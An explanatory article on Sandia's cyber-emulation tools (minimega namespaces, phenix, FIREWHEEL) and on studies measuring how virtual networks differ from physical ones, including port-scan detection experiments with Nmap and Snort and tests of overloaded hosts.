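A namespace is an isolated copy of an experiment with its own machine names, settings, network names and control channel. Two namespaces can each contain a machine called desk0 on an OFFICE network, and the two machines use different VLANs. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *minimega 2.4 release notes*, everything in minimega has run inside a namespace since that version. Deleting a namespace kills its machines, stops its recordings and frees its VLAN numbers.

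Sandia National Laboratories' *Module 50*, the namespace tutorial from 2016, describes namespaces as multitenancy among "cooperating users". The separation prevents accidents, but a user can still deliberately join a network in another namespace by typing the network's full name. Namespaces also share hardware, so heavy load in one can slow down others on the same host, and a recording of a host's whole switch may include traffic from several experiments.

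minimega uses disk snapshots by default. A guest reads from the original disk image but writes its changes to a temporary file, and it reads changed data back from that file. The original never changes, so hundreds of guests can start from one image. If an attacker deletes every document on a desktop, the experimenter can return to a clean state by discarding the guest and launching a new one from the same image.

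The new guest has to boot, and it starts with nobody logged in and no programs open. `vm save` stores a running machine's memory as well as its disk, so that a guest can start from a later point, and `ns save` does this for a whole namespace. In 2016 this worked only for guests without a disk, which ruled out an ordinary Windows desktop. The saved memory and disk files need to be used together because the memory refers to the contents of the disk.

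In snapshot mode, minimega uses a fast but unsafe disk cache that ignores a guest's requests to write data out immediately, so the temporary file may lack the guest's last changes even after a clean shutdown. An experimenter who wants to examine an attacked disk afterwards can choose a safer cache mode before launching the guest, or flush the cache by hand before copying the file.

### A ten-machine example

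The following sketch, saved as `office.mm`, uses minimega's current syntax to describe a small company's network with six desktops, two servers and a router, plus an attacker on the outside. It assumes that the disk images already contain miniccc.

```
vm config memory 4096
vm config disks desktop.qcow2
vm config networks OFFICE
vm launch kvm desk[0-5]

vm config memory 2048
vm config disks server.qcow2
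vm config networks SERVERS
vm launch kvm server[0-1]

vm config disks attacker.qcow2
vm config networks OUTSIDE
vm launch kvm attacker

clear vm config
vm config kernel minirouter.kernel
vm config initrd minirouter.initrd
vm config networks OUTSIDE OFFICE SERVERS
vm launch kvm gw

router gw interface 0 10.0.0.1/24
router gw interface 1 10.0.1.1/24
router gw interface 2 10.0.2.1/24
router gw dhcp 10.0.0.0 range 10.0.0.2 10.0.0.2
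router gw dhcp 10.0.1.0 range 10.0.1.2 10.0.1.7
router gw dhcp 10.0.2.0 range 10.0.2.2 10.0.2.3
router gw commit

vm start gw
shell sleep 10
vm start all
```

The router, gw, is the only machine on all three networks. The `dhcp` lines set the addresses it hands out on each. It has ten seconds to start before the other machines boot and request addresses.

The experimenter builds the network in a namespace, starts a recording, and has the attacker scan the servers with Nmap:

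```
namespace trial1
read office.mm
capture pcap vm gw 2 servers.pcap
cc filter name=attacker
cc test-conn tcp 10.0.2.2 80 wait 10s
cc exec nmap -oN /tmp/scan.txt 10.0.2.0/24
cc recv /tmp/scan.txt
```

The `test-conn` line checks whether the attacker can reach a web server on one of the servers. If this fails, the experimenter knows that the network or the server is faulty before interpreting the scan. The experimenter records traffic at the router's connection to the servers, which would include all the probes. The recording would miss an attack from one desktop on another, because that traffic doesn't cross the router. To capture it, the experimenter would also have to record at the desktops.

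Once the scan has finished and the results are copied, the reset takes three commands:

```
clear namespace trial1
namespace trial2
read office.mm
```

The new network has the same machines, addresses and disks as the old one. The experimenter could also leave out the `clear` command and run both copies side by side. Each copy has 32 GB of guest memory and three VLANs. A host with 1 TB would hold about 30 copies if every guest used all its memory. minimega's default range has almost 4,000 VLAN numbers, enough for about 1,300 copies, so memory would usually run out first.

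The script omits most features of a real office. The six desktops start out identical, with the same documents and passwords and no users. Making them different requires more commands for each machine, which soon makes the script hard to maintain.

### phenix, SCORCH and FIREWHEEL

phenix, which Sandia uses to run its industrial control system emulations, handles this configuration work. In its software record for version 7.0, Sandia National Laboratories describes it as an abstraction layer on top of minimega. As Sandia National Laboratories' *Workflow* explains, the experimenter writes a topology file, which lists the machines, addresses and connections, and can add a scenario file, which lists the apps to apply to them. The same office could have one scenario with ordinary users and another with monitoring software, without any change to the topology.

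An app is a separate program that changes the experiment's description. At each stage of the experiment, phenix runs the app with the name of the stage and the full description as structured text, and the app returns an updated description. Because apps only read and write text, a laboratory can write its own in any programming language. One app in Sandia National Laboratories' *phenix apps* writes a settings file into selected guests so that minimega's traffic generator starts with the right options. phenix then passes the finished experiment to minimega, which boots the guests and puts the files into them.

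The installation guide from Sandia National Laboratories starts an experiment with three commands:

```
phenix config create /phenix/topologies/helloworld.yaml
phenix exp create my_first_experiment -t helloworld
phenix exp start my_first_experiment
```

The same steps are available in a web interface, where a user can also open any guest's screen in a browser tab and check a map of the network's state. Sandia National Laboratories' *Welcome to phenix* warns that the ready-made version has login switched off by default. Anyone who can reach its web page can control its experiments, so the guests should not have access to it.

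SCORCH automatically takes an experiment through its stages repeatedly and collects the output each time, using components that Sandia distributes alongside the phenix apps. In the office example, the stages would be building the network, starting the recording, running the scan, saving the results and cleaning up.

FIREWHEEL, Sandia's platform for very large emulations, is an alternative to phenix. An experimenter builds the network from reusable parts called Model Components. One component might describe an office network, and another the software to install on its machines. According to a Sandia release record, most FIREWHEEL experiments run on an emulation tool such as minimega. Experiments described in phenix and FIREWHEEL can therefore end up as the same kind of virtual machines. FIREWHEEL is designed particularly for running one experiment under many different settings.

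### Building a model from a real network's records

With all these tools, somebody still has to describe the network, which is difficult when an organisation's records are out of date. In *Automated Discovery for Emulytics*, Crussell, Fritz and Urias (2020) generated the description from data and tested the method on SCinet, the temporary network built for the Supercomputing 2016 conference.

Their software works like a compiler. Parsers read router settings, network scans or recorded traffic and combine them in a graph of machines and connections. A second program goes through the graph and writes minimega commands from templates. One template might turn every machine marked as Windows into a Windows guest, while a default template turns everything else into a Linux container. Experimenters can swap templates to produce a more or less detailed model from the same graph.

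For SCinet, the team worked out the network's structure from the settings of five routers made by four manufacturers. They took the list of attached devices from the logs of the server that assigned addresses, which recorded 9,525. Judging by the device names, at least 2,100 ran Android, 1,900 were iPhones, 500 were iPads and 71 ran Windows. Together these were slightly less than half the total.

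The resulting script had more than 128,000 minimega commands, about 15 for each machine. It launched 8,416 containers on ten hosts in just over 14 minutes. The team had started with 9,525 machines but discarded those whose address or name duplicated another's. They attributed the duplicates to flaws in their log parser. Fritz's talk gave a much shorter launch time, but the paper's figure is more useful for planning because the paper states the number of containers and hosts.

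The model reproduced the network's layout and little else. Phones, laptops and tablets all became Linux containers, and nothing imitated their users. The team compared diagrams of the emulation, the graph and the real network, but acknowledged that they would need a more rigorous check before drawing conclusions about SCinet itself. They argued that many uses, such as testing a firewall between two parts of the network, don't need that much rigour. But a firewall's performance also depends on its traffic, and this model had no realistic traffic.

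They made a similar argument about larger networks. Most clusters can't run 250,000 Windows machines, so the experimenter should run Windows only on the machines that matter and use containers for the rest. That works when the experimenter can tell in advance which machines matter. An intruder who chooses a path through the network may reach a container that has none of the files or weaknesses of the machine it replaced.

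### Nearly 800 runs in three weeks

The SCinet model was launched to show that the method works. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and at Sandia used minimega for repeated experiments. They ran it on DETER, the security testbed, to test three prototypes from Searchlight, a DARPA programme to help organisations prioritise their important internet traffic. *Case Studies in Experiment Design on a minimega Based Network Emulation Testbed* (Kocoloski, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) reports nearly 800 runs in about three weeks.

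APROPOS was a prototype for working out a network's layout from inside the network. The team tested it on twelve topologies they had written themselves, so they could compare its results with the actual layouts. It found the correct paths in several topologies, including a ring that sent traffic in only one direction, but missed cases where routers split traffic across equally good paths.

More than 500 of the runs tested Fresnel, which identifies types of traffic even inside encrypted tunnels. These runs used a network of 18 machines and 26 mixes of file transfers, remote typing and video, with about 19 runs per mix. The paper does not report how much results varied between runs with the same mix.

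The team averaged 38 runs a day. An example run of the remaining prototype, DQM, lasted ten minutes, and 38 runs of that length would take a little over six hours. The team could therefore have reached this pace without running many copies at once, although set-up time would add to the total.

The team found minimega intuitive for simple early experiments, but wrote extra software as the experiments became more complex. In minimega, the experimenter lists the networks each machine belongs to. When every connection is a separate cable between two machines, the experimenter has to name each cable and enter the name correctly on both ends, which becomes error-prone for a router with many connections. The team added commands such as `connect_vms h0 c0` and wrote software to translate them into minimega's format. They also described the traffic in a single file.

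DQM exposed a limit in how minimega imitates cables. Two guests connected by a "cable" actually communicate through the host's software switch, which learns where each hardware address is from the frames that arrive. DQM redirected traffic through extra machines, so frames with the same address appeared in unexpected places or took different routes in each direction, and the switch lost packets or sent them everywhere. A real cable would have delivered them because it doesn't learn addresses. Kocoloski and colleagues solved this by programming the switch in advance with the two ends of each such connection.

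The researchers found disk snapshots one of minimega's most useful features. Many routers could share one image, and a team member's mistake could not corrupt it for the others. To change an image, one designated person started it without a snapshot and edited it. Their experience shows that minimega can run hundreds of small experiments in a few weeks, but these experiments were all scripted, so the researchers knew beforehand what each machine would do.

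### Releases, licences and outside users

Sandia has published open-source versions of minimega, FIREWHEEL and the SCEPTRE packages, which include phenix. The FIREWHEEL release record lists version 2.7 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows modification and commercial use. phenix 7.0 dates from June 2023. Sandia rebuilds the prebuilt version of phenix whenever a developer changes the main branch, so two laboratories that install it a month apart may get different software. A group that wants to repeat an experiment should record the exact build.

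The January 2026 command reference for minimega covers version 2.9, although the Department of Energy's software catalogue also lists a version 3.0. The update suggests that Sandia National Laboratories still maintains the tool, but the tutorials are out of date. Sandia's *Module 11*, for example, teaches the `vm migrate` command for saving a machine, but the reference marks that command as deprecated in favour of `vm save`.

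The Searchlight team is the best-documented group of users outside Sandia. It is less clear whether the National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, builds its cyber range on these tools. The closest public link is a student project at the Colorado School of Mines, apparently for that laboratory. The project's requirements list minimega as the main platform for running virtual machines and phenix for configuring the network, but they apply to a network the students were to build, so they do not establish what software the laboratory's own range uses.

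## How virtual networks differ from physical ones

An experimenter who can launch the same virtual network hundreds of times still needs to know whether it behaves like the real one. Virtual hardware changes the speed, number and arrival times of packets, which ruins some experiments but doesn't affect others.

### Fidelity depends on the question

Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches the real system in the respects that a particular question depends on, so the same emulation can have high fidelity for one question and low fidelity for another. Suppose a company wants to know whether its firewall lets a visitor's laptop reach the payroll server. A copy of the network with the right addresses and firewall rules gives the right answer even if it runs ten times slower than the original. The same copy gives a wrong answer if the company asks whether the payroll server can handle the load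 on the last day of the month.

In *A Fidelity Framework for Small Arms Combat*, Murton, Johnston and colleagues set the fidelity of each element in a simulated battle according to the simulation's purpose, and suggest extending this approach to cybersecurity. In their example, an attack on a guarded site, the bomb that breaches the gate needs a detailed model because the user wants to know who can get through the hole, but the soldiers can follow scripts. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluating Emulation-based Models of Distributed Computing Systems* (2017) applies similar reasoning to emulation and calls for the strongest evidence when a model has to predict something about the real world. Models can also be used for training and generating ideas, which have different goals.

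*Gotham Testbed* (2022), which describes a testbed for internet-connected devices, instead treats fidelity as a list of five features: adjustable memory and processors, real software on every machine, real malware, links with adjustable delay and loss, and complex topologies. The list is useful for building a general-purpose testbed, but a testbed could have all five features and still deliver packets in bunches that a real network would spread out.

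### How a packet leaves a guest

On a physical computer, the operating system divides data into packets and hands them to a driver, the program that operates the network card. The card puts them on the cable. In a guest, the driver operates an imitation card. The hypervisor takes the packets from the imitation card and passes them to the host's software switch, which delivers them to another guest or to the host's physical card. These extra steps use the host's processor, so they add delay and lower the maximum speed.

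This overhead depends on the virtual network card. The e1000 imitates a real Intel card, so most operating systems already have a driver for it, but the hypervisor has to reproduce the card's behaviour in detail, which is slow. The alternative, virtio, has no physical counterpart. Its driver is designed to work with the hypervisor and transfers data with fewer interruptions. minimega uses e1000 by default.

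Segmentation offloading can reduce the number of packets in a virtual network. An ordinary Ethernet frame carries at most 1,500 bytes of data. To save processor time, an operating system can pass the network card a much larger block and let the card split it into frames. Two virtual machines on the same host aren't connected by a cable, so the receiver may get the block whole instead of in many frames.

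Because guests take turns on the processor, packets can also queue up while a guest waits, and its replies may then leave in a burst. Gabert reported 750 Linux guests on machines with 16 processor cores, or about 47 guests per core. If all 47 were busy and each held the core for 3 milliseconds at a time, a packet could wait

$$46 \times 3\ \text{ms} = 138\ \text{ms}$$

for its guest's turn. Delays on an office network are usually below a millisecond. Sandia built a tool called Staghorn that pauses all the guests together with the packets in transit. Researchers can use it to restart a run from a chosen moment and measure how much the results diverge from there.

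### One web server on two testbeds

Sandia measured these effects with a simple experiment. Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2019), in *Virtually the Same*, connected a web client and a web server through a switch, first on physical machines and then in virtual ones. The client, ApacheBench, requested the same page as often as it could for 90 seconds, up to 500,000 times, over ten parallel connections. The pages were 500 bytes, 1 MB or 16 MB. The team repeated each experiment ten times.

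Each guest had 2 GB of memory, eight virtual processors and the same Linux kernel as the physical machines. The team compared the requests completed by the application, the calls programs made to the operating system, and the packets and delays on the network. They called two averages similar if they were within 10% of each other, a threshold they described as arbitrary. The table gives some of their averages.

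| Measure | Page and link speed | Physical | virtio | e1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per second | 500 B, 1 Gbps | 14,420 | 13,590 | 6,476 |
| Requests per second | 16 MB, 1 Gbps | 6.97 | 7.09 | 7.05 |
| Requests per second | 500 B, 10 Gbps | 13,080 | 13,631 | 6,734 |
| Requests per second | 16 MB, 10 Gbps | 50.0 | 44.5 | 13.2 |
| Read calls per request | 16 MB, 1 Gbps | 8,346 | 5,072 | 5,955 |
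| Read calls per request | 16 MB, 10 Gbps | 4,099 | 4,103 | 4,687 |
| Packets per request | 500 B, 1 Gbps | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Packets per request | 1 MB, 1 Gbps | 67.7 | 77.3 | 105.7 |
| Variation in delay (ms) | 500 B, 1 Gbps | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The results for 16 MB pages at 1 Gbps agreed closely because the link was nearly full. Seven such pages a second come to about 0.9 Gbps, so any reasonably fast machine would have got the same result. The 500-byte pages are a better test of the machines because they used only about 6% of the link. With these pages, virtio was 6% slower than the physical server and e1000 was 55% slower.

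The two testbeds also used different hardware. The physical tests used machines with 24 logical processors and 1 and 10 Gbps network cards. The virtual tests used newer hosts with 64 logical processors and 100 Gbps cards, which the team slowed down in software. The newer processors may have masked some of the overhead of virtualization. For small pages on the 10 Gbps link, virtio outperformed the physical server, and the team suspected that the software limiting virtio's bandwidth was the cause.

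Most of the trouble with e1000 came from its driver. In many runs, all connections stalled for 13 seconds or a multiple of 13 seconds. The server behaved as if its data had not arrived, although the client had confirmed receipt. According to the guest's logs, the kernel had repeatedly reset the network card after its queue of outgoing packets got stuck. The team linked this to a known bug. A researcher who kept minimega's default card could have underestimated the web server's speed by more than half.

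Offloading also strongly affected e1000 in an earlier talk with the same title, *Virtually the Same*. Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2017) ran a similar 60-second test with offloading on and off. With a single client worker, e1000 completed 914 transactions with offloading and 282 without it. The physical machines completed 879 with offloading and 883 without it, and virtio completed 916 both times. Without offloading, an e1000 guest probably spends much of its time passing small packets through the slow emulated card.

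### Differences below the surface

The server sent the same number of bytes per request on every testbed, but the operating systems handled them differently. For a 16 MB page at 1 Gbps, the physical client made 8,346 read calls and the virtio client made 5,072, or 39% fewer. At 10 Gbps the two differed by only 0.1%, because the physical machines had switched to a different card and driver, which halved their read calls. By this measure, the two physical cards differed more from each other than virtio did from either, so an experimenter who wants to match a physical network has to specify which card it uses.

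A 1 MB page fills about 685 ordinary Ethernet frames, yet the recordings from the physical testbed contain only 68 packets per request. Each recorded packet must have averaged at least 15,000 bytes, ten times what a frame can carry. The recorder probably ran on the physical machines themselves and captured blocks of data before the network card split them into frames. A sensor on the cable would have counted ten times as many packets, so neither set of recordings matches what such a sensor would record.

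The virtio virtual card reproduced the server's speed more closely than e1000 did, but the server's timing less closely. For small pages, the variation in delay between client and server was 0.26 milliseconds on the physical testbed, 0.25 with e1000 and 0.10 with virtio. Crussell and colleagues warned that virtio's smoother network could hide problems that irregular delays cause in practice.

To compare how the software behaved, the team also recorded the order of its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. They turned each recording into a Markov chain, a diagram in which every call has a certain probability of following another. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its steps:

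$$P(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} p(s_i \to s_{i+1})$$

In one example, a program opens a file, reads two lines and closes it. If the steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.25, the sequence has a probability of about 0.19.

The client's chains had the same structure and almost the same probabilities on all testbeds, but the server's chains differed on up to 22% of the possible steps. The team also checked recordings against chains from the physical testbed. For each virtual card, 100 comparisons produced 26 steps that were missing from the chain. Physical recordings checked against other physical recordings produced 32. All of these steps came from the start of the runs. By this measure, physical runs differed from each other at least as much as virtual runs differed from them.

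The probabilities themselves were less useful. Virtio's sequences were about $10^{33{,}288}$ times less probable than the physical ones, a difference of roughly 4% per call over two million calls. The e1000 sequences were far more probable than those from the physical machines used to build the chain, which makes no sense if probability measures similarity. The team suspected that the chains failed because they accounted for only one previous call.

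### How the measurements went wrong

The tools that Crussell and colleagues used to record their experiments also affected the results. They slowed the physical machines more than the virtual ones, probably because the packet recorder ran on the physical machines and not on a separate host, and this made the two testbeds look more alike. When the team repeated some tests without the tools, the physical server handled 16,459 requests a second for small pages at 1 Gbps and virtio handled 14,373, a gap of 13% instead of 6%. For 16 MB pages at 10 Gbps, the gap was 30% instead of 11%. The team concluded that the virtual testbed was within 10% of the physical one in many cases, but without the recording tools both of these gaps exceed 10%.

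The team went on to run more than 10,000 experiments on three clusters over three years, mostly varying the page size, the virtual network card and the bandwidth. The experiments produced over half a petabyte of data. *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds* (Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, 2019) again found that offloading varied greatly between testbeds, which changed the numbers of packets and read calls. Many system-call sequences became identical once the team ignored how often a program repeated a read. The programs did the same work in the same order but received their data in different portions.

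Much of the paper is about mistakes. The team had recorded packets on the host for virtual machines but inside the machine for physical ones, which hid the virtual network card's effects on the packets. With many containers running, their system-call recorder lost events and corrupted the results. Crussell and colleagues write in their slides for the paper that it gave no warning. The packet recorder, by contrast, reports how many packets it drops.

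Repeating the experiments exposed other faults. minimega had a rare bug in its recording function that caused crashes, and it sometimes left container file systems behind after an experiment. The guests' recordings were too large for minimega's normal file transfer, so the team had guests write to a separate disk. Unclean guest shutdowns sometimes damaged that disk and lost data. To save space, the team also stored averages for each run, which omit the spread, but they kept the original recordings.

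The large number of runs also caused a statistical problem, because with enough data almost any difference becomes statistically significant, even a 0.1% change in delay that no user would notice. Comparing many measures at once also produces some significant differences by chance. Crussell and colleagues therefore recommend considering the size of a difference as well as its significance. They found very little variation between identical runs for most measures and suggested that this kind of work may not need so many repetitions. Virtio's packet counts in their first study were an exception, averaging 1,087 per 16 MB page with a standard deviation of 706, against 46 on the physical testbed.

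Later work at Sandia is less reassuring about variation. For *DRE*, Thorpe, Coffey and colleagues (2025) released a worm in an emulated port refuelling station and varied how often infected machines contacted the attacker. They expected a clear trend, but noise obscured any effect. Most of the noise came from the worm, which spread in an unpredictable order and could infect the same machine repeatedly until the machine ran out of memory. A physical network would presumably have shown much of this variation too, so better virtual hardware would not have removed it. Tarman, Rollins and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing reproduced cyber experimentation studies across different emulation testbeds*, warn that even minor differences in configuration between testbeds can change the results.

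Both comparisons with physical machines gave each guest plenty of resources. The team had only begun to test crowded hosts when they published their lessons. With up to 80 pairs of clients and servers on the same hardware, performance fell sooner than expected. With two or four pairs, each client sometimes performed better than the client in a single pair running alone, and the team did not explain why. Their results for one idle pair of hosts are weak evidence of how a host with hundreds of busy guests would perform. Sandia's SECURE project later tested overloaded hosts separately.

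### Four hard cases and an easy one

An attack that consists of finding a password in a file and using it to log in elsewhere works the same way on physical and virtual hardware, because the server compares the password with its stored record in both cases. The attack fails in an emulation only if the experimenter left out the file, the account or its permissions. The web server measurements have almost no bearing on this kind of attack.

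Virtual networks affect some detectors that rely on packet timing more than others. The Snort rule from the port-scan example works over a minute, so a difference of 0.2 milliseconds matters only if the fifth refusal arrives almost exactly at the limit. The same applies to a detector that looks for malware contacting its server every few minutes. But on a virtio network, delays vary less than half as much as on the physical one, so a detector that recognises a relayed connection by an extra delay of 0.2 milliseconds would look more reliable than it is. On a crowded host, delays of many milliseconds could make the same detector useless.

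Offloading causes a similar problem for detectors that use packet sizes. Experimenters can switch offloading off so that the guests produce packets of normal size. In the 2017 tests, this did not reduce transactions with virtio but cut them by more than two-thirds with e1000.

Malware that checks for a virtual machine is harder to handle, because its behaviour depends directly on the difference between model and reality. Gabert proposed a general measure of that difference. A program $D$ examines a system and answers 1 if it takes the system for an emulation. Its advantage is

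$$\text{Adv}(D) = \left|\Pr[D(E) = 1] - \Pr[D(R) = 1]\right|,$$

where $E$ is the emulation and $R$ the real system. A program that answers 1 for 95% of virtual machines and 5% of physical ones has an advantage of 0.9. If no program does better than 0, the two are indistinguishable. Gabert noted that the difficulty lies in deciding what $D$ may examine. A program that sees only a web server's replies may have almost no advantage, while one that can read the names of the disk and network card would often recognise a virtual machine immediately.

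Malware that checks for virtual machines may stay quiet in the emulation but spread on physical desktops, so the experiment would make the network look safe when it isn't. Experimenters can hide some of the signs, for instance by using e1000 instead of virtio, but they are unlikely to find them all. The check matters much less when the real target is virtual. Many company servers are virtual machines, and Gabert pointed out that a copy of one can go straight into a model. Malware that won't run on the copy wouldn't run on the original either. HADES, the platform Sandia National Laboratories is developing to study intruders inside an emulated network, works only as long as the intruder can't tell that the network is emulated.

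Exploits that depend on memory layout mostly still work on virtual machines. In a buffer overflow, the attacker writes past the end of a memory area to take control of a program. The virtual machine's own kernel decides where the program's memory lies, so the same software behaves as it would on a physical machine if the virtual processor offers the same protections. *Firmware Re-hosting Through Static Binary-level Porting* (2021) tested this under harder conditions, with firmware, the built-in software of a device, moved from its hardware to an emulator. Within the function under attack, an overflow followed exactly the same path through the code in both places and left identical contents in the affected memory.

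The exceptions involve memory or software that belongs to the host. Rowhammer attacks change data by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells in a memory chip, so running one in a guest would test the host's chips. A kernel exploit run in a container would attack the host's kernel, and if it succeeded, the attacker could get out of the experiment.

An exploit against a device driver works only if the guest runs that driver. A guest with an e1000 card can reproduce a flaw in the e1000 driver, as happened by accident with the 13-second stalls. The physical machines in the same study used other drivers. To reproduce a flaw in the driver for a laptop's Wi-Fi chip, the experimenter has to connect the real device to the guest or write an accurate imitation of it.

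Emulated devices can be inaccurate without anyone noticing. *What Your Firmware Tells You Is Not How You Should Emulate It* (2022) criticises counting an emulator as successful because the firmware doesn't crash or hang. Firmware doesn't fully describe how its hardware behaves, so an emulator built from the firmware alone relies on guesses for the rest. How much this matters depends on the purpose. *LEMIX* (2025) argues that finding most vulnerabilities in embedded software may not require exact execution. *FirmCure* (2026) requires its highest level of fidelity, where the device's web service fully responds to requests, for reproducing an exploit. *SoK* (2026), a large study of emulators for the firmware of small ARM processors, lists checking their fidelity as an unsolved problem.

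## Checking a run and comparing it with a real system

Verifying an emulation means checking that it ran as its designers intended, while validating it means checking that it resembles the real system closely enough for the question being studied. An emulation can pass either check and fail the other.

In the port-scan example, an attacker looks for vulnerable field devices and Snort raises an alarm at the fifth refused connection. Suppose the emulation runs alone on a large machine. Every guest starts, the virtual network loses no packets, and Snort counts every refusal, so the run passes verification. But if the real field devices have slow processors and take two seconds to refuse a connection, the emulated alarm comes too early. The emulation then fails validation for questions about when the alarm is raised, though it could pass for questions about which devices the attacker finds.

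Suppose a team has shown that the emulation matches a real substation, and then starts fifty copies on one machine to save time. The copies compete for the processor and Snort falls behind, so these runs fail verification even though the model is still valid.

Tarman and colleagues take their definition of validation from engineers who check computer models against physical experiments. In that field, the person using the result usually decides how much error is acceptable. Cyber emulation has no such standard practice. Webb, Wu and colleagues note in *Verifying the Usefulness of Experimental Data from Virtual Test Beds* that it lacks the established techniques of fields such as nuclear weapons and aerospace.

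### The scanning study

Most of Sandia's work on both checks uses port scans. *Cyber threat modeling and validation*, by Vugrin, Cruz and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of a port scan and a set of emulation experiments. The scenario draws on the 2016 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid.

A router joins the two parts of the emulated network. One part is the control centre, with the attacker's workstation. The other contains eight substations with three field devices each, and Snort monitors all the traffic there. The field devices, router, workstation and Snort machine make 27 guests. In the original experiment they ran on one physical machine with 32 processor cores and 512 GB of memory.

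The four devices that accept a connection have an open port, and Nmap disconnects from them at once because it needs no more information. The eight that refuse have a closed port. On the other twelve, a firewall filters the port and no reply comes back, so Nmap has to wait for a timeout before it retries or gives up. Snort's alarm therefore depends on the eight devices with closed ports, which are of no use to the attacker.

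The attacker can change how many devices Nmap probes together and how long it waits between probes. The team tested a fast setting, with groups of six and a 5-second delay, and a slow one, with groups of four and a 10-second delay. Nmap probed the devices in either a fixed or a random order, and the network either delivered every packet or dropped 10% of them at random. Combining these choices gives eight scenarios.

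For each run, the researchers recorded how many open, closed and filtered devices Nmap had identified by each second. They also measured the time from the first recorded packet to Snort's first alert. From many runs, they could estimate the probability that Snort had detected the scan by a given moment.

The mathematical model follows the scan one group of devices at a time. If the order is random, the first group of six contains $f$ filtered, $c$ closed and $o$ open devices with probability

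$$P(f,c,o) = \frac{\binom{12}{f}\binom{8}{c}\binom{4}{o}}{\binom{24}{6}}$$

The model then calculates which of these devices answer and which time out, and repeats this until Nmap has finished with every device. The result is a tree of possible scans, each with a probability. For example, a first group with at least five closed devices could set off the alarm immediately. The probabilities of such groups add up to 924 out of 134,596, or about 0.7% of fast scans, if the network loses no packets.

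Scanning slowly did not help the attacker at these settings. In figures that Pinar and colleagues took from the emulation and the mathematical model, Snort detects the 30-second fast scan with a probability of 0.69 and the 61-second slow scan with a probability of 0.70. The slow scan probably wasn't slow enough, because eight refusals spread over about a minute still fall mostly within one 60-second window.

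### Fifty copies on one machine

Running many copies of an experiment at once saves time. A thousand slow scans take about 17 hours one after another, but would take under two hours with ten running at a time. In *Verification of Cyber Emulation Experiments Through Virtual Machine and Host Metrics*, Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues (2022) tested how many copies can run at once before the results change.

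Thorpe and colleagues built on Brandon Heller's 2013 Stanford thesis, which proposed "network invariants". These are properties that should hold in any emulated network, so a violation reveals an error in the timing. Thorpe and colleagues were more concerned with experiments that run short of processor time or memory, and they looked for warning signs in measurements of the guests and the host.

To overload a machine deliberately, they ran the scan in one namespace, then in several in parallel, and so on up to 50 copies on a single physical machine. They kept the total number of scans the same at each level. They also fixed the scanning order and turned off the random packet loss, so that most of the remaining variation would come from the emulation itself. They treated the results from a single copy as the truth because a lone copy is the least likely to run short of resources.

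The alarm sounded later on average with 20, 33 and 50 copies, and its timing varied much more from scan to scan. In a few scans, it sounded very late. Twenty copies of this network contain 540 guests, or about 17 per core on a machine like the one in the original experiment.

The team used two measures to decide which results had changed. The first, Tukey's multiple comparison test, compares the average alarm times for every pair of levels and allows for the number of comparisons. The averages at 20, 33 and 50 copies differed significantly from the average for one copy, while those at lower levels did not. Because this test only compares averages, it could miss a case where half the alarms came early and half came late. The team therefore also calculated a ratio of acceptability, which is the share of the other scans that fell within the range containing the middle 95% of alarm times for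 a single copy.

This range may be stricter than the question requires. When the scanning order is fixed and no packets are lost, alarm times can cluster within milliseconds, so a scan could fall outside the range because of a delay that no defender would notice. A high ratio is good evidence that the extra copies did no harm, but a low ratio doesn't show that the results are useless.

### Warning signs in the host

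An experimenter with a new scenario may not know how many copies the machine can handle. Thorpe and colleagues wanted indicators that experimenters could use to identify unreliable runs without knowing that limit. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, such as a maximum system load, which is roughly the number of programs running or waiting for a processor. The experimenter discards any run that crosses the threshold.

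A threshold can be so strict that it discards good runs or so loose that it keeps bad ones. To evaluate an indicator, the team compared whether it marked each run as good or bad with whether the run's result had fallen inside the acceptable range.

Pinar and colleagues report that, for the scan, the runs that differed from the single-copy results could be identified by their system load and throughput. In a second scenario, where Snort monitors for malware contacting its command-and-control server, the useful measurements were system load and stolen cycles. Stolen cycles are processor time that a guest was ready to use while the hypervisor was serving another guest.

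In that malware scenario the team tested up to 40 copies, and the machine was overloaded at 20 and 40 but not at 10. Each copy had four guests, so 20 copies had 80 guests, compared with 540 for the scan. The number of guests is therefore a poor guide to how many copies a machine can run. The malware scenario sent more than 1,000 packets a second past Snort in every copy, whereas most of the field devices in the scan did almost nothing. Thorpe and colleagues accept that the best measurement and threshold may depend heavily on the scenario, so a team with a different experiment would have to repeat the overload test.

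Measuring the machine also uses its resources. Thorpe and colleagues cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which taking measurements 10 to 1,000 times a second slowed an emulation with hundreds of virtual machines on one host. Thorpe and colleagues measured every 5 or 10 seconds and saw no sign of this. But a fast scan lasts about 30 seconds, so they took only three to six measurements per scan and could have missed a short burst of load.

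The overload test finds errors that grow with the load, but it assumes that a lone copy is correct. The faulty e1000 network card stalled web connections for 13 seconds on hosts with plenty of spare capacity. If the same fault affected every scan, it would be part of the baseline and the test would not reveal it. Pinar and colleagues add that, besides finding the machine's limit, running many namespaces on one host exposed some very subtle bugs.

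### Rebuilding the experiment at Texas A&M

To find errors that occur in every copy of an emulation, the experimenters had to compare the emulation with something outside it. The SECURE team did this in stages, using testbeds that differed more and more from its own. The table shows what each testbed used in place of the field devices.

| Devices | Sandia's emulation | Texas A&M's emulation | Sandia's physical cluster | Texas A&M's hardware testbed |
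|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 open | Virtual machines | Containers | Physical computers | Real industrial devices |
| 8 closed | Virtual machines | Containers | Physical computers | Emulated devices |
| 12 filtered | Virtual machines | Containers | Physical computers | Firewall rules in a switch |

Tarman and colleagues describe how a group at Texas A&M University rebuilt the experiment with CORE, the Common Open Research Emulator. CORE ran each device as a container, and all the containers shared one virtual machine with 16 processors and 32 GB of memory. The Texas group used the same versions of Nmap and Snort as Sandia. Each group ran 100 scans for each of the eight scenarios.

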